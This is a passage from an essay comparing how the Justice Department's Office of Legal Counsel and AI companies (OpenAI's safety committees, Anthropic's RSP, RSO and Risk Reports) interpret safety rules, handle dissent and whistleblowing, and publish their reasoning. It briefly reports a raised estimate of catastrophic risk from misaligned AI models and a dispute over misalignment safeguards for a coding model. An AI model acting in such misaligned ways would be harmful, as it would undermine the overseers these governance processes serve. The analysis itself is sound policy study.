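OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave the committee firmer support. The company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the plan, so it agreed to terms under which the SSC belongs to the nonprofit foundation, not the business. The committee's chair may attend the business's board meetings but may not sit on the board, and the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders'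 returns. If OpenAI quietly weakened the committee, the two attorneys general would have grounds to object. Neither OLC nor Anthropic's RSO has an outside guarantor of this kind.

The separation is still weak in some respects. When the new structure began, nearly all the other foundation directors sat on the board of the business too. The foundation also owned about 26% of the business, so its charitable budget grows when OpenAI's value does. A committee member who owns no shares can still belong to an organisation that benefits when the committee gives its approval.

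### OpenAI's board against its staff, November 2023

On paper, few boards have been as independent as OpenAI's was in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, a majority of its six directors had no equity, and the directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. They could dismiss the chief executive at any time.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it and giving almost no details. The directors also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By the following Wednesday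 OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it properly, but he was reinstated within five days. They had no financial interest in the company, but the employees they needed to keep it running did. Employees had been expecting a chance to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many also seem to have trusted Altman more than a board that would not explain its decision.

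The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman is an imperfect test of whether a safety body can say no. According to OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board acted within its discretion and fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board also lacked accurate information about how the company applied its safety rules, and could not oversee them without it.

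The prospect of mass resignations helped the Justice Department's lawyers against Bush in March 2004, but at OpenAI the same threat defeated the board. An interpreter's actual independence therefore depends partly on whom the staff would resign to support.

The LTBT could face something similar if its directors dismissed Amodei over a safety ruling. The founders would still have their voting bloc, many employees have a fortune in newly listed shares, and Anthropic has about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments that depend on continued growth. The trustees would have one advantage over OpenAI's old board, because Anthropic has told investors in advance that its mission may come before their returns. They would also need to explain themselves quickly enough for the staff to listen, which that board did not do.

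The table sets the five questions against each body. "Not public" means that searches found no published answer.

| Body | Who appoints? | Who can remove? | Gain from a yes | Carries out the policy? | Who frames the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLC (its head) | The President, with Senate consent; acting heads need none | The President, at will | No shares; possible promotion | Normally no | The White House or agency that asks |
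| RSO | Not public | Not public | About $20 billion in shares at the offer price, if Kaplan still holds the post | Yes | Staff who draft the risk assessments, and often the RSO |
| SAG | OpenAI's chief executive or a designee, for one-year terms | No published rule; leadership can decline to reappoint | Individual holdings not public | Probably in part, as safety leaders | Staff who write the reports; the SAG can ask for more |
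| SSC | The foundation's board | Presumably the foundation's board | Individual holdings not public; the foundation owns part of the business | No | Mostly management; the SSC can demand reports |
| LTBT | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Not public | No financial stake | No | Mostly Anthropic, through briefings; the LTBT can order an external review |

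## Ways to dissent

Even an interpreter with nothing to gain can misread a rule, and colleagues are often the first to notice. For example, an OpenAI engineer might have disagreed in February 2026 with the company's view that GPT-5.3-Codex needed no misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The engineer could have argued against that view before the company settled on it. Afterwards, the engineer could have recorded the disagreement without accusing anyone, reported the company for breaking its own framework, or gone public, probably after resigning.

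The law mostly protects whistleblowers who report a breach. Someone who thinks a rule was misread often can't point to one, because under the official reading nobody broke the rule. So for each channel, it matters who receives the objection, whether they have to answer it, whether it reaches someone who can reverse the reading, and whether the dissenter has any protection.

### Arguing with OLC

OLC invites argument before it decides. According to a 2010 memorandum by David Barron, then its acting head, the office asks the requesting agency for its own legal analysis. It also seeks the views of other agencies with expertise or a special interest, when that is helpful and the requester's need for confidentiality allows it.

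Dissent sometimes works, at least in part. In January 2002 Yoo and a colleague drafted an opinion that the Geneva Conventions did not protect al Qaeda prisoners and that the President could also deny their protection to the Taliban. William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, replied within days that the draft's factual assumptions and legal analysis were "seriously flawed". OLC issued much the same opinion anyway. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, then took the argument to President Bush, who decided that the Conventions did apply to the war with the Taliban, though he still denied its fighters prisoner-of-war status. Unlike Taft, the NSA's lawyers had no draft opinion on Stellar Wind to object to and no cabinet member to take an objection further.

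OLC's opinions carry no published dissents, so disagreement is mostly hidden once an opinion is issued, although OLC often describes an agency's losing argument in order to reject it. Leaving out dissents is defensible because agencies need one answer and a dissent would help anyone who wanted to sue. But a dissent also helps later readers find problems in an opinion, and without one Philbin had to find the missing fifteen-day provision himself.

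Officials elsewhere in the government can also find it difficult to put an objection on file. In February 2006 Philip Zelikow, an adviser to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, wrote a memo disputing OLC's view that the CIA's interrogation techniques were compatible with the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. He told a Senate committee in 2009 that he had later heard that officials should collect and destroy all copies. One survived in the State Department's files, and the department released it in 2012.

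The State Department has a better arrangement for disagreements about foreign policy. Since 1971 its staff have been able to send objections to senior leaders through a Dissent Channel, and the policy planning staff has to reply. Government lawyers who disagree with OLC seem to have no equivalent.

### Reporting a secret opinion, or leaking it

Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to Congress, such as a serious violation of law involving classified information, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. The employee first takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has fourteen days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee can still approach the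 committees, but must follow the agency head's instructions on protecting secrets.

This works badly for someone who thinks a secret opinion is wrong. The inspector general would have to find a violation credible after the Justice Department had concluded there was none, possibly without seeing its reasoning. Addington refused to show the Stellar Wind opinions even to the NSA's own inspector general. The committees can hold hearings, and Congress can change the law, but neither can withdraw an OLC opinion. The 1998 act also did not ban retaliation. President Obama banned it by directive in 2012, and Congress followed in 2014, but employees have to seek a remedy inside the executive branch. Neither ban protects employees who leak classified information to the press.

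OLC also interprets the whistleblower law. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine, and the intelligence community's inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. OLC concluded that it was not an "urgent concern" under the statute, because the call was not an intelligence activity under the Director of National Intelligence's authority. The director therefore did not have to send it to Congress. The complaint reached Congress only after weeks of political pressure. Nearly seventy inspectors general later objected to the opinion in a joint letter.

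Complaining to agency lawyers did not help in 2001 either. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, has said that he took his concerns about the surveillance to an agency lawyer that autumn, and that the lawyer told him the White House had approved it and it was legal.

Thomas Tamm, a lawyer in the Justice Department office that took applications to the FISA court, went to the press. Michael Isikoff told his story in *Newsweek* in December 2008. Tamm noticed that some applications skipped the normal procedure and went only to the chief judge. Colleagues referred to something called "the program", and a supervisor told him she assumed it was illegal. He approached a former colleague who worked for a Senate committee, without success. In the spring of 2004 he called the *New York Times* from a pay phone in a Washington subway station. He was one of about a dozen sources for the story the paper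 published in December 2005.

FBI agents searched Tamm's home in 2007, and the Justice Department did not drop its criminal investigation until 2011. In 2016 he accepted a public censure from the District of Columbia's highest court for revealing a client's confidences. The disciplinary charges also faulted him for not taking his concerns to a higher authority in the department. He did have allies among his superiors, since Comey and Goldsmith had been ready to resign over the programme in March 2004. But the programme was secret, so he had no way of knowing that, and the criticism sounds unfair given that the Attorney General had been certifying the programme for years.

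### Anthropic's feedback and its reporting policy

At Anthropic, staff can dispute an interpretation while the company prepares a Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, staff experts draft the report, and Anthropic then asks for internal feedback, especially on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the RSO. After approving the report, they must send it and the feedback to the board and the LTBT.

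This process gives staff a better way to dissent than an OLC lawyer has. A tester who thinks colleagues are reading "significantly" too narrowly can write that down, and the objection should reach directors who can overrule management. But nobody has to answer it, and in most cases the directors see it only after the decision. It is also unclear whether they get the comments in full or in summary. Risk Reports come every three to six months, not with each release, so an interpretation adopted for a launch in between might not come up for comment until the model is already public.

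In a December 2025 policy, Anthropic set out a separate process for reporting breaches. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, the process covers only suspected breaches of the RSP, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. Employees and directors can use the process, and apparently so can research partners and outside evaluators. Staff can start with an informal inquiry. Formal reports, which can be anonymous, go through a commercial reporting system to the RSO, or to Anthropic's president if they are about the RSO.

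So the person who interpreted the policy also judged, by default, complaints that someone had broken it. The 2026 RSP now requires that staff have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This last rule may change little in practice, because Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder, a longtime board member, and the chief executive's sister.

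Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, document the findings, take proportionate corrective action if the report is substantiated, and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, "whether substantiated or not". If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and may tell the public.

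The quarterly updates are probably the most useful part for someone who disputes an interpretation, because such a complaint is likely to be marked unsubstantiated. An investigator has to know what the policy means before deciding whether anyone broke it, and the RSO decides what it means. The alternative recipient can take the complaint but has no stated power to adopt a different reading. It is also unclear whether a complaint about the RSO's interpretation counts as one about the RSO's conduct, and the policy seems to leave that decision to the RSO as well. If it doesn't count, the rule about a board member never applies.

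### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI accepts complaints that don't allege a breach. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed AI safety only in terms of violations of law, regulation or company policy. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate category of "AI Safety Concerns", which includes any good-faith concern that its models could harm customers, other people or society. The category covers gaps in the launch process, inadequate safeguards and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. Drew reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the update followed similar steps by Anthropic.

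OpenAI prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussion first. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the company has run since April 2024. Compliance consults internal experts. It can then escalate the concern to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC, or conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making.

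That second outcome is a problem for anyone who disputes an interpretation. OpenAI says the review is meant to find out whether the right people are deciding with enough information. If an engineer thinks the right people had all the facts and still misread the rule, reviewers could close the complaint without addressing it. Elsewhere in the policy, the company tells staff that if a decision was well-intentioned, well-reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is often true, but the engineer is disputing whether the decision was well-reasoned.

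Compliance's review of a safety concern is explicitly not a formal investigation. Someone who reports misconduct can expect an acknowledgement within two business days and, normally, an update within thirty days. Someone who raises a safety concern is promised only that Compliance will follow up and say when its review has ended, with no timetable for either. Breaking a company safety policy counts as misconduct only if the breach was intentional or also illegal, so a good-faith misinterpretation usually falls under the weaker process for safety concerns. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to investigate any reported breach of that framework "appropriately" and to correct it if the report is substantiated. But the framework sets no timetable and directs staff to report breaches through the policy on raising concerns.

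Members of the SAG have no special way to dissent. The SAG's chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI's framework does not provide for a minority opinion. OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, so the record may include a member's objection. If leadership rejects the SAG's recommendation, the framework does not provide a way for the group to appeal to the SSC. A member could still use the policy on raising concerns, like any other employee, but Compliance might refer the complaint to the SAG or to the same senior leadership that rejected the recommendation.

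### What the law adds

Company promises against retaliation protect employees less than they seem to. AIWI notes that internal policies generally create enforceable rights only when they do so explicitly, and that most US technology workers can be dismissed at will. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because most people complain to their employer first, and internal reporters would therefore make up most of the cases even if the risks were equal.

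California's SB 53 gives an enforceable right to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Employees are protected even if they are wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

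If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI's policy directs staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for reports of this kind.

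The act leaves out many staff. A researcher who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents probably falls outside it, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The act is also poorly suited to disputes about the companies' main policies. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the one the act requires, so misreading the Preparedness Framework is not automatically a violation. In cybersecurity the difference may not matter much, because the top risk tier in the newer Frontier Governance Framework nearly repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical. A narrow reading of one would probably carry over to the other.

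European staff have somewhat clearer terms. In an appendix to its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI protects good-faith reports of possible breaches of EU law, even where the interpretation of that law is uncertain. It also acknowledges that EU law can protect people who go public, for instance after an authority has failed to act in time or when the danger is imminent. But the uncertainty has to be about EU law, so a dispute over what "hardened" means in a company framework qualifies only if a legal duty depends on it.

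Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no one broke the law. They could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to federal court, and an employment contract could not waive those rights. The bill does not appear to have become law.

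### Leaving and going public

Employees can resign without permission, but doing so has sometimes been expensive. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and risking their vested shares. The company then dropped the practice. That July, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* described a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission in which whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators.

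OpenAI now recognises a right to report to government agencies, but its confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets outside legally protected disclosures. Anthropic promises in the RSP not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The RSP contains no similar promise about confidentiality agreements.

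Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not claim that OpenAI had misread a threshold or violated its framework.

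Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was worried about what the race would lead to, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quoted him as saying that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

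Both his supporters and his critics called him a whistleblower. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported that he rejected the label because he thought he had revealed no secrets and was only saying in public what researchers discuss in private. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have begun to vest, but he kept his stake in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported that in November he told an audience at Stanford he was not sure he had been right to leave, and that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research.

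Some people at AI companies dissent publicly and keep their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Even Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. A serving OLC lawyer would be very unlikely to do the same over a secret opinion.

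We can still learn little from these departures about how to get an interpretation reversed, because neither Leike nor Coxon was disputing one in public. The lawyers who threatened to resign in 2004 objected to a particular programme and, unlike someone who has already left, could offer to stay if Bush changed it.

### A threshold read too narrowly

Suppose a company decides that saving a biology student a week of work on a weapon is not "significant" help, so its new model stays below the threshold. One of the model's testers thinks this reading is much too narrow. Nobody hid any data or skipped a test, and the definition allows either reading. The table shows what would happen to this complaint in each channel, and the two government rows use a comparable dispute over a legal opinion.

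| Channel | Does it take the complaint? | Must anyone answer? | Can it reach someone able to reverse the reading? | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLC, before it issues an opinion | Yes, from an agency that knows about the question | No | Yes, OLC itself | None specific |
| Intelligence whistleblower law | Doubtful without a serious violation or abuse | The inspector general, on credibility, within 14 days | Not directly; Congress can investigate or legislate | A ban on retaliation, but no lawsuit |
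| Anthropic, Risk Report feedback | Yes | No | Yes, the board | No specific promise |
| Anthropic, noncompliance report | Probably, if the tester calls it a breach | The company must investigate and record its findings | Yes, the board, through quarterly updates | Company promise |
| OpenAI, AI Safety Concern | Yes | Compliance must say when its review ends; the company also promises to investigate an alleged breach of the Preparedness Framework | Only if Compliance escalates it | Company promise |
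| SB 53 | Only with reasonable cause to believe there is a violation or a catastrophic danger | Monthly updates, for reports made through the internal channel | Not directly; the Attorney General can sue over a violation | Enforceable in court |
| Leaving or going public | Yes | No | Only through outside pressure | Little, apart from limits on non-disparagement clauses |

Anthropic's feedback process fits this complaint best, because the tester can dispute how the rule was interpreted without accusing anyone, and the board still sees the objection. The tester can also raise the complaint in this form under OpenAI's policy, but Compliance can close it by finding that the right people made the decision.

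At both companies, the tester would get a firmer response by making a stronger accusation. If the tester calls the narrow reading a breach of the RSP, Anthropic must investigate. If the tester calls it a breach of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises an appropriate investigation, and if the tester calls the breach intentional or illegal, OpenAI's misconduct process applies, with its deadlines. A tester who only thinks that colleagues made an honest mistake about one word would have to exaggerate to qualify for the misconduct process. A careful person probably wouldn't, and under OpenAI's policy a tester who knowingly made a false claim would lose protection against retaliation.

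## Records of reasoning and who may read them

A tester who wants to challenge a narrow reading of a threshold needs access to a written record of that reading and the reasons for it. Outsiders need a published version. An organisation can keep such a record without giving testers or the public access to it. Yoo explained his theory of Stellar Wind in writing, for example, but the NSA's lawyers could not get a copy and the public did not know it existed.

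| Record | Written down? | Who inside can read it? | Who outside can read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLC formal opinion | Yes | The official who asked and OLC's lawyers, unless secrecy rules exclude them | Anyone, if OLC decides to publish it |
| OLC oral advice | Not always | Usually only the people who heard it | Usually nobody |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Yes | At least 200 employees in full; other regular-clearance staff with minimal redactions | Anyone, with redactions |
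| An RSO ruling on what the policy means | No published rule | No published rule | Anyone, if Anthropic mentions it |
| A SAG recommendation | Yes | Leadership; other employees can request a summary | Anyone, to the extent OpenAI describes it |

### What OLC writes down

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) keeps good records of its formal opinions, so another lawyer can find out years later who asked for an opinion, what they asked and who checked the answer. *Best Practices for OLC Opinions*, a 2005 memo from Steven Bradbury to the office's lawyers, describes the routine. A deputy and a staff lawyer write the opinion, a second deputy reviews it, and all three sign a control sheet. If the opinion is unclassified, staff add it to an internal database. They also keep a file with the original request and the views of interested agencies.

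These files make a system of precedent possible. OLC lawyers ordinarily give great weight to earlier opinions and are not supposed to depart from them lightly. The 2004 *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* adds that the office should never disregard a precedent without a detailed explanation, whichever party was in power when OLC issued it. Following precedent makes it harder for the office to give a new President a more convenient answer. But precedent restrains only lawyers who can read it, and Bybee ran OLC without access to Yoo's surveillance opinions.

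The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gives a lot of advice without a formal opinion. David Barron wrote in *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) that the office frequently gives controlling advice orally or by e-mail. This is often sensible, since an official with a meeting in two hours can't wait for a second deputy to review the advice. However, oral advice may leave no record for a colleague to check or a later lawyer to cite.

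Oral advice also makes it harder to write an honest opinion afterwards. emptywheel's *Steven Bradbury* quotes a 2005 e-mail, apparently by James Comey, about a CIA prisoner. Comey wanted OLC to limit an interrogation opinion to that prisoner's case. When told that the office does not give advice about the past, he replied that OLC had already given oral advice on the prisoner's treatment and would only be confirming it in writing, "something they do quite often". A lawyer who had since decided the treatment was illegal would have to tell interrogators that OLC had been wrong to approve it.

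### What OLC chooses to publish

Dellinger and colleagues wanted OLC to publish its written opinions promptly unless it had strong reasons not to, and to keep roughly the same policy under every President. They thought the government should publicly explain any decision to disregard a statute on constitutional grounds, except where the need for secrecy was most compelling.

Bradbury put more weight on confidentiality in his 2005 memo. He described most opinions as confidential advice to senior officials, and said OLC would publish some opinions useful to a wider audience. He thought confidentiality mattered especially for opinions on the President's constitutional powers, including his powers as commander in chief. These overlap heavily with the opinions that Dellinger and colleagues most wanted the public to see. Stellar Wind was still secret when Bradbury wrote the memo, and its legal defence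 depended partly on the President's constitutional powers.

Barron had signed the 2004 principles, and as acting head of OLC in 2010 he moved official policy part of the way towards them. He adopted a presumption that the office would publish its "significant" opinions fully and promptly. He also promised that OLC would not refuse a request for an opinion merely to avoid embarrassment or hide possible mistakes. An internal committee with at least one career lawyer decides what to publish, after asking the agencies concerned whether they object.

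The exceptions are broad. OLC can withhold an opinion to protect classified information, law enforcement, internal deliberations or attorney-client confidentiality. Nearly every OLC opinion is advice from a lawyer to a client, so the last exception could cover almost all of them.

On 16 July 2010, the date of his best-practices memo, Barron also signed an opinion concluding that it could be lawful to kill Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen who had joined al Qaeda in Yemen. A drone strike killed al-Aulaqi in September 2011. The public first saw a redacted version of the opinion in 2014, after a federal appeals court in New York ruled that officials had given up the secrecy of the legal reasoning by discussing it publicly. The Office of Legal Counsel now lists the opinion among its released records. The exception for classified information had outweighed the presumption of publication, even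 though an opinion on whether the government may kill a citizen without trial is clearly significant.

Outsiders don't know how many OLC opinions remain unpublished, and First Branch Forecast's *The OLC SUNLIGHT Act brings much needed transparency to DOJ legal opinions* (2019) pointed out that neither the public nor Congress had a complete list. OLC can publish quickly when it wants to. According to the Justice Department's *Office of Legal Counsel* page, OLC posted an opinion on a magnet school programme on 5 November 2026, the day it was issued, and two opinions in September within a day of their dates. Anyone who judges OLC by its published work is relying on a sample that OLC selected.

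### Are the opinions "working law"?

Several groups have tried to get more opinions through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act lets people request government records, and its "reading-room" provision makes agencies publish some records without a request, including final opinions in cases they decide and interpretations they have adopted. Agencies can withhold privileged legal advice and internal deliberations. But the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that this privilege does not cover documents that embody an agency's "effective law and policy", which lawyers call its working law.

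The argument for disclosing OLC opinions is simple:

1. Agencies have to disclose their working law.
2. Agencies treat OLC's opinions as binding statements of the law.
3. OLC's opinions are therefore working law, and the government has to disclose them.

The government replies that the conclusion does not follow, because OLC only advises. If OLC tells an agency that a plan is lawful, the agency still has to decide whether to carry it out and whether to adopt OLC's reasoning.

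The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that reply in 2014, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sought an OLC opinion on how the FBI could obtain telephone records. The court ruled that OLC had no power to set FBI policy and that the FBI had not adopted the opinion as its own. In 2019 it relied on that decision to reject a claim by Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, for all of OLC's formal opinions and an index of them (Justia, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. DOJ*, 2019).

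The district court dismissed most of a case brought by another watchdog, the Campaign for Accountability. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigated the case, the group won in April 2024 on its remaining claim, which covered opinions that resolve disputes between agencies. These are probably the best candidates for disclosure, because each agency submits its legal arguments and OLC decides between them, much as a court would.

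The D.C. Circuit nevertheless ruled for the government on 17 October 2025. It held that these opinions are neither an agency's working law nor final opinions in the adjudication of cases, as Bloomberg Law's *Group Denied Access to DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Opinions* (2025) reported. The group also lost its claim to opinions that determine private rights or interpret duties over which agencies have no discretion, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Rules Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel Is Not Required*.

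In the same decision, the D.C. Circuit (2025) acknowledged that agencies customarily treat OLC's conclusions as binding and that the office publishes "only a chosen few" opinions. So an agency that loses a dispute before OLC will follow its opinion, but the public has no right to have that opinion published automatically.

Older opinions are easier to get because, since 2016, agencies have been unable to use the privilege for internal deliberations to withhold records that are at least 25 years old. In *Freedom of Information Act Request*, Nogueira (2019) asked for every formal opinion from before 15 February 1994, exactly 25 years before the request, on behalf of five scholars and two organisations. They especially wanted a 1984 opinion, by then 35 years old, that they believed dealt with NSA surveillance outside FISA.

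### Bills to require disclosure

Congress could require publication whatever the courts make of the current law. Senator Russ Feingold introduced the OLC Reporting Act in September 2008. It would have made the Attorney General tell Congress when OLC concluded that a statute did not bind the executive branch, if the opinion relied on any of four grounds:

- The statute was unconstitutional.
- OLC had interpreted the statute to avoid a conflict with the President's powers.
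- OLC had presumed that the statute did not apply to the executive branch.
- A later statute had displaced it without expressly saying so.

Federal law already required the Justice Department to notify Congress when it refused to enforce a statute it considered unconstitutional. Feingold's bill would have required notice on more grounds. Its second ground would probably have covered Yoo's reading of FISA as optional, and its fourth would probably have covered Goldsmith's reliance on the 2001 resolution.

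Attorney General Michael Mukasey opposed the bill, partly because he thought executive privilege and the President's control over classified information made it unconstitutional. He also argued that officials would stop asking for advice if they expected Congress to see it, and that OLC lawyers would write less candidly. He complained repeatedly that the bill covered opinions on plans the government might never carry out.

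Cluchey, in *Transparency in OLC Statutory Interpretation*, proposed a compromise that largely meets that complaint. No programme could rely on an opinion exempting the executive branch from a statute until thirty days after Congress received the opinion. Officials could still get confidential advice about a plan and then drop the plan. But the fixed wait would be a problem in an emergency. President Bush signed the first Stellar Wind order 23 days after the September 11 attacks, so Cluchey's rule would have delayed the programme even if OLC had written a sound opinion immediately.

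Senators Tammy Duckworth and Patrick Leahy introduced a broader bill in March 2022, according to First Branch Forecast's *New Office of Legal Counsel Transparency Bill Would End Secret Law* (2022). EPIC's *Senators Duckworth and Leahy Re-Introduce DOJ OLC Transparency Act* explains that it would have required publication of past and future opinions, except classified material. The Attorney General would have had to explain redactions and give Congress an unredacted copy. An earlier version set a 48-hour deadline for publishing new opinions, according to BillSponsor's *Senate Bill 3334*. Neither version became law, and a search found no reintroduction in 2025 or 2026.

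In April 2026 testimony, the advocacy group CREW (2026) also asked House appropriators to direct OLC to publish its opinions, with exceptions for cases such as specific, identifiable harm to national defence or foreign policy. Instructions in a committee report are weaker than a statute, but agencies have reason to take them seriously because appropriators control their budgets.

### The case for confidentiality

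Protecting candour is a good reason to keep some opinions private. An official may ask whether a plan is legal and drop it when OLC says it isn't. If OLC routinely published such answers, other officials might not ask. The case for privacy is much weaker once the government acts on an opinion. Feingold cited testimony from an OLC deputy that the interest in confidentiality is then "completely different" and that such opinions should become public "as fast as possible".

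Cluchey also doubts that officials would stop asking OLC for opinions, because they want the protection from prosecution that an opinion gives. That is probably right for a programme as risky as Stellar Wind, but for a smaller question an official might just ask the agency's own lawyer, or get an answer from OLC by telephone.

Classified facts are harder to deal with. OLC can often redact how a programme works and publish the legal argument, but sometimes the argument itself reveals that the programme exists. If OLC had announced in November 2001 that the President could intercept calls without FISA orders, foreign governments and terrorists would have guessed that he was doing it. This justified keeping Yoo's opinion from the public, but not from the NSA's lawyers, who already knew about the surveillance.

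### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has committed to publishing more of its reasoning than OLC does. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, a Risk Report covers Anthropic's publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. For these models, Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, its tests and their results, and its safeguards. It must also assess the remaining risk, discuss whether it has crossed a threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

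The company must also report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described last time and explain whether its decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors in a high-risk industry, it must describe what it knows about their models and safeguards. It must also list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

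The August 2026 report included some unflattering information. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the classifiers meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

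thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been sceptical of these reports and had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. That may be slightly too generous, since the RSP requires the company to report noteworthy departures from its safeguards. He also added the condition that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which a reader of the public version can't check.

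Anthropic's reasons for redacting a report include complying with the law, protecting intellectual property, preventing harm and preserving privacy. Since July 2026, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief justification. Anthropic had already marked a redaction in an earlier report, whose table of contents lists item 7.7 as "[Appendix redacted]" without saying what the appendix is about.

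Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and its redactions prevent readers from meaningfully judging its conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each declare that a report is that heavily redacted. Anthropic found in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, so heavy redactions in the next Risk Report would probably require an external review.

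Until July, Anthropic had to share fully unredacted reports with all regular-clearance staff. Now it has to share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest of the regular-clearance staff a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said it made the change because some information was both material to its risk assessment and so sensitive that fewer people should see it, especially as the company grew.

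Two hundred readers is still far more than the handful of Justice Department officials who knew about Stellar Wind in its early years. But Anthropic says the information it may now keep from most staff can be important to the assessment. The company relies on employees with the full report to object if the public version conceals too much, and it does not specify how it chooses them. They would be a much better check if they included safety researchers who had no part in writing the report than if they were all managers.

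Anthropic's earlier practice was more open in this respect. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted passages to an internal team assigned to challenge the report, to technical employees more broadly, and to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It asked the internal team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate. In 2026 METR also saw five passages that were left out of a public report, as it noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

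Even a complete Risk Report might not record a ruling by the RSO. Anthropic has to discuss whether it has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't have to list competing readings of the threshold or explain why the RSO chose one. If the report concludes that a model gives a biology student no "significant" help, readers may have to infer from the test results what the company means by the word.

### What OpenAI publishes about the SAG

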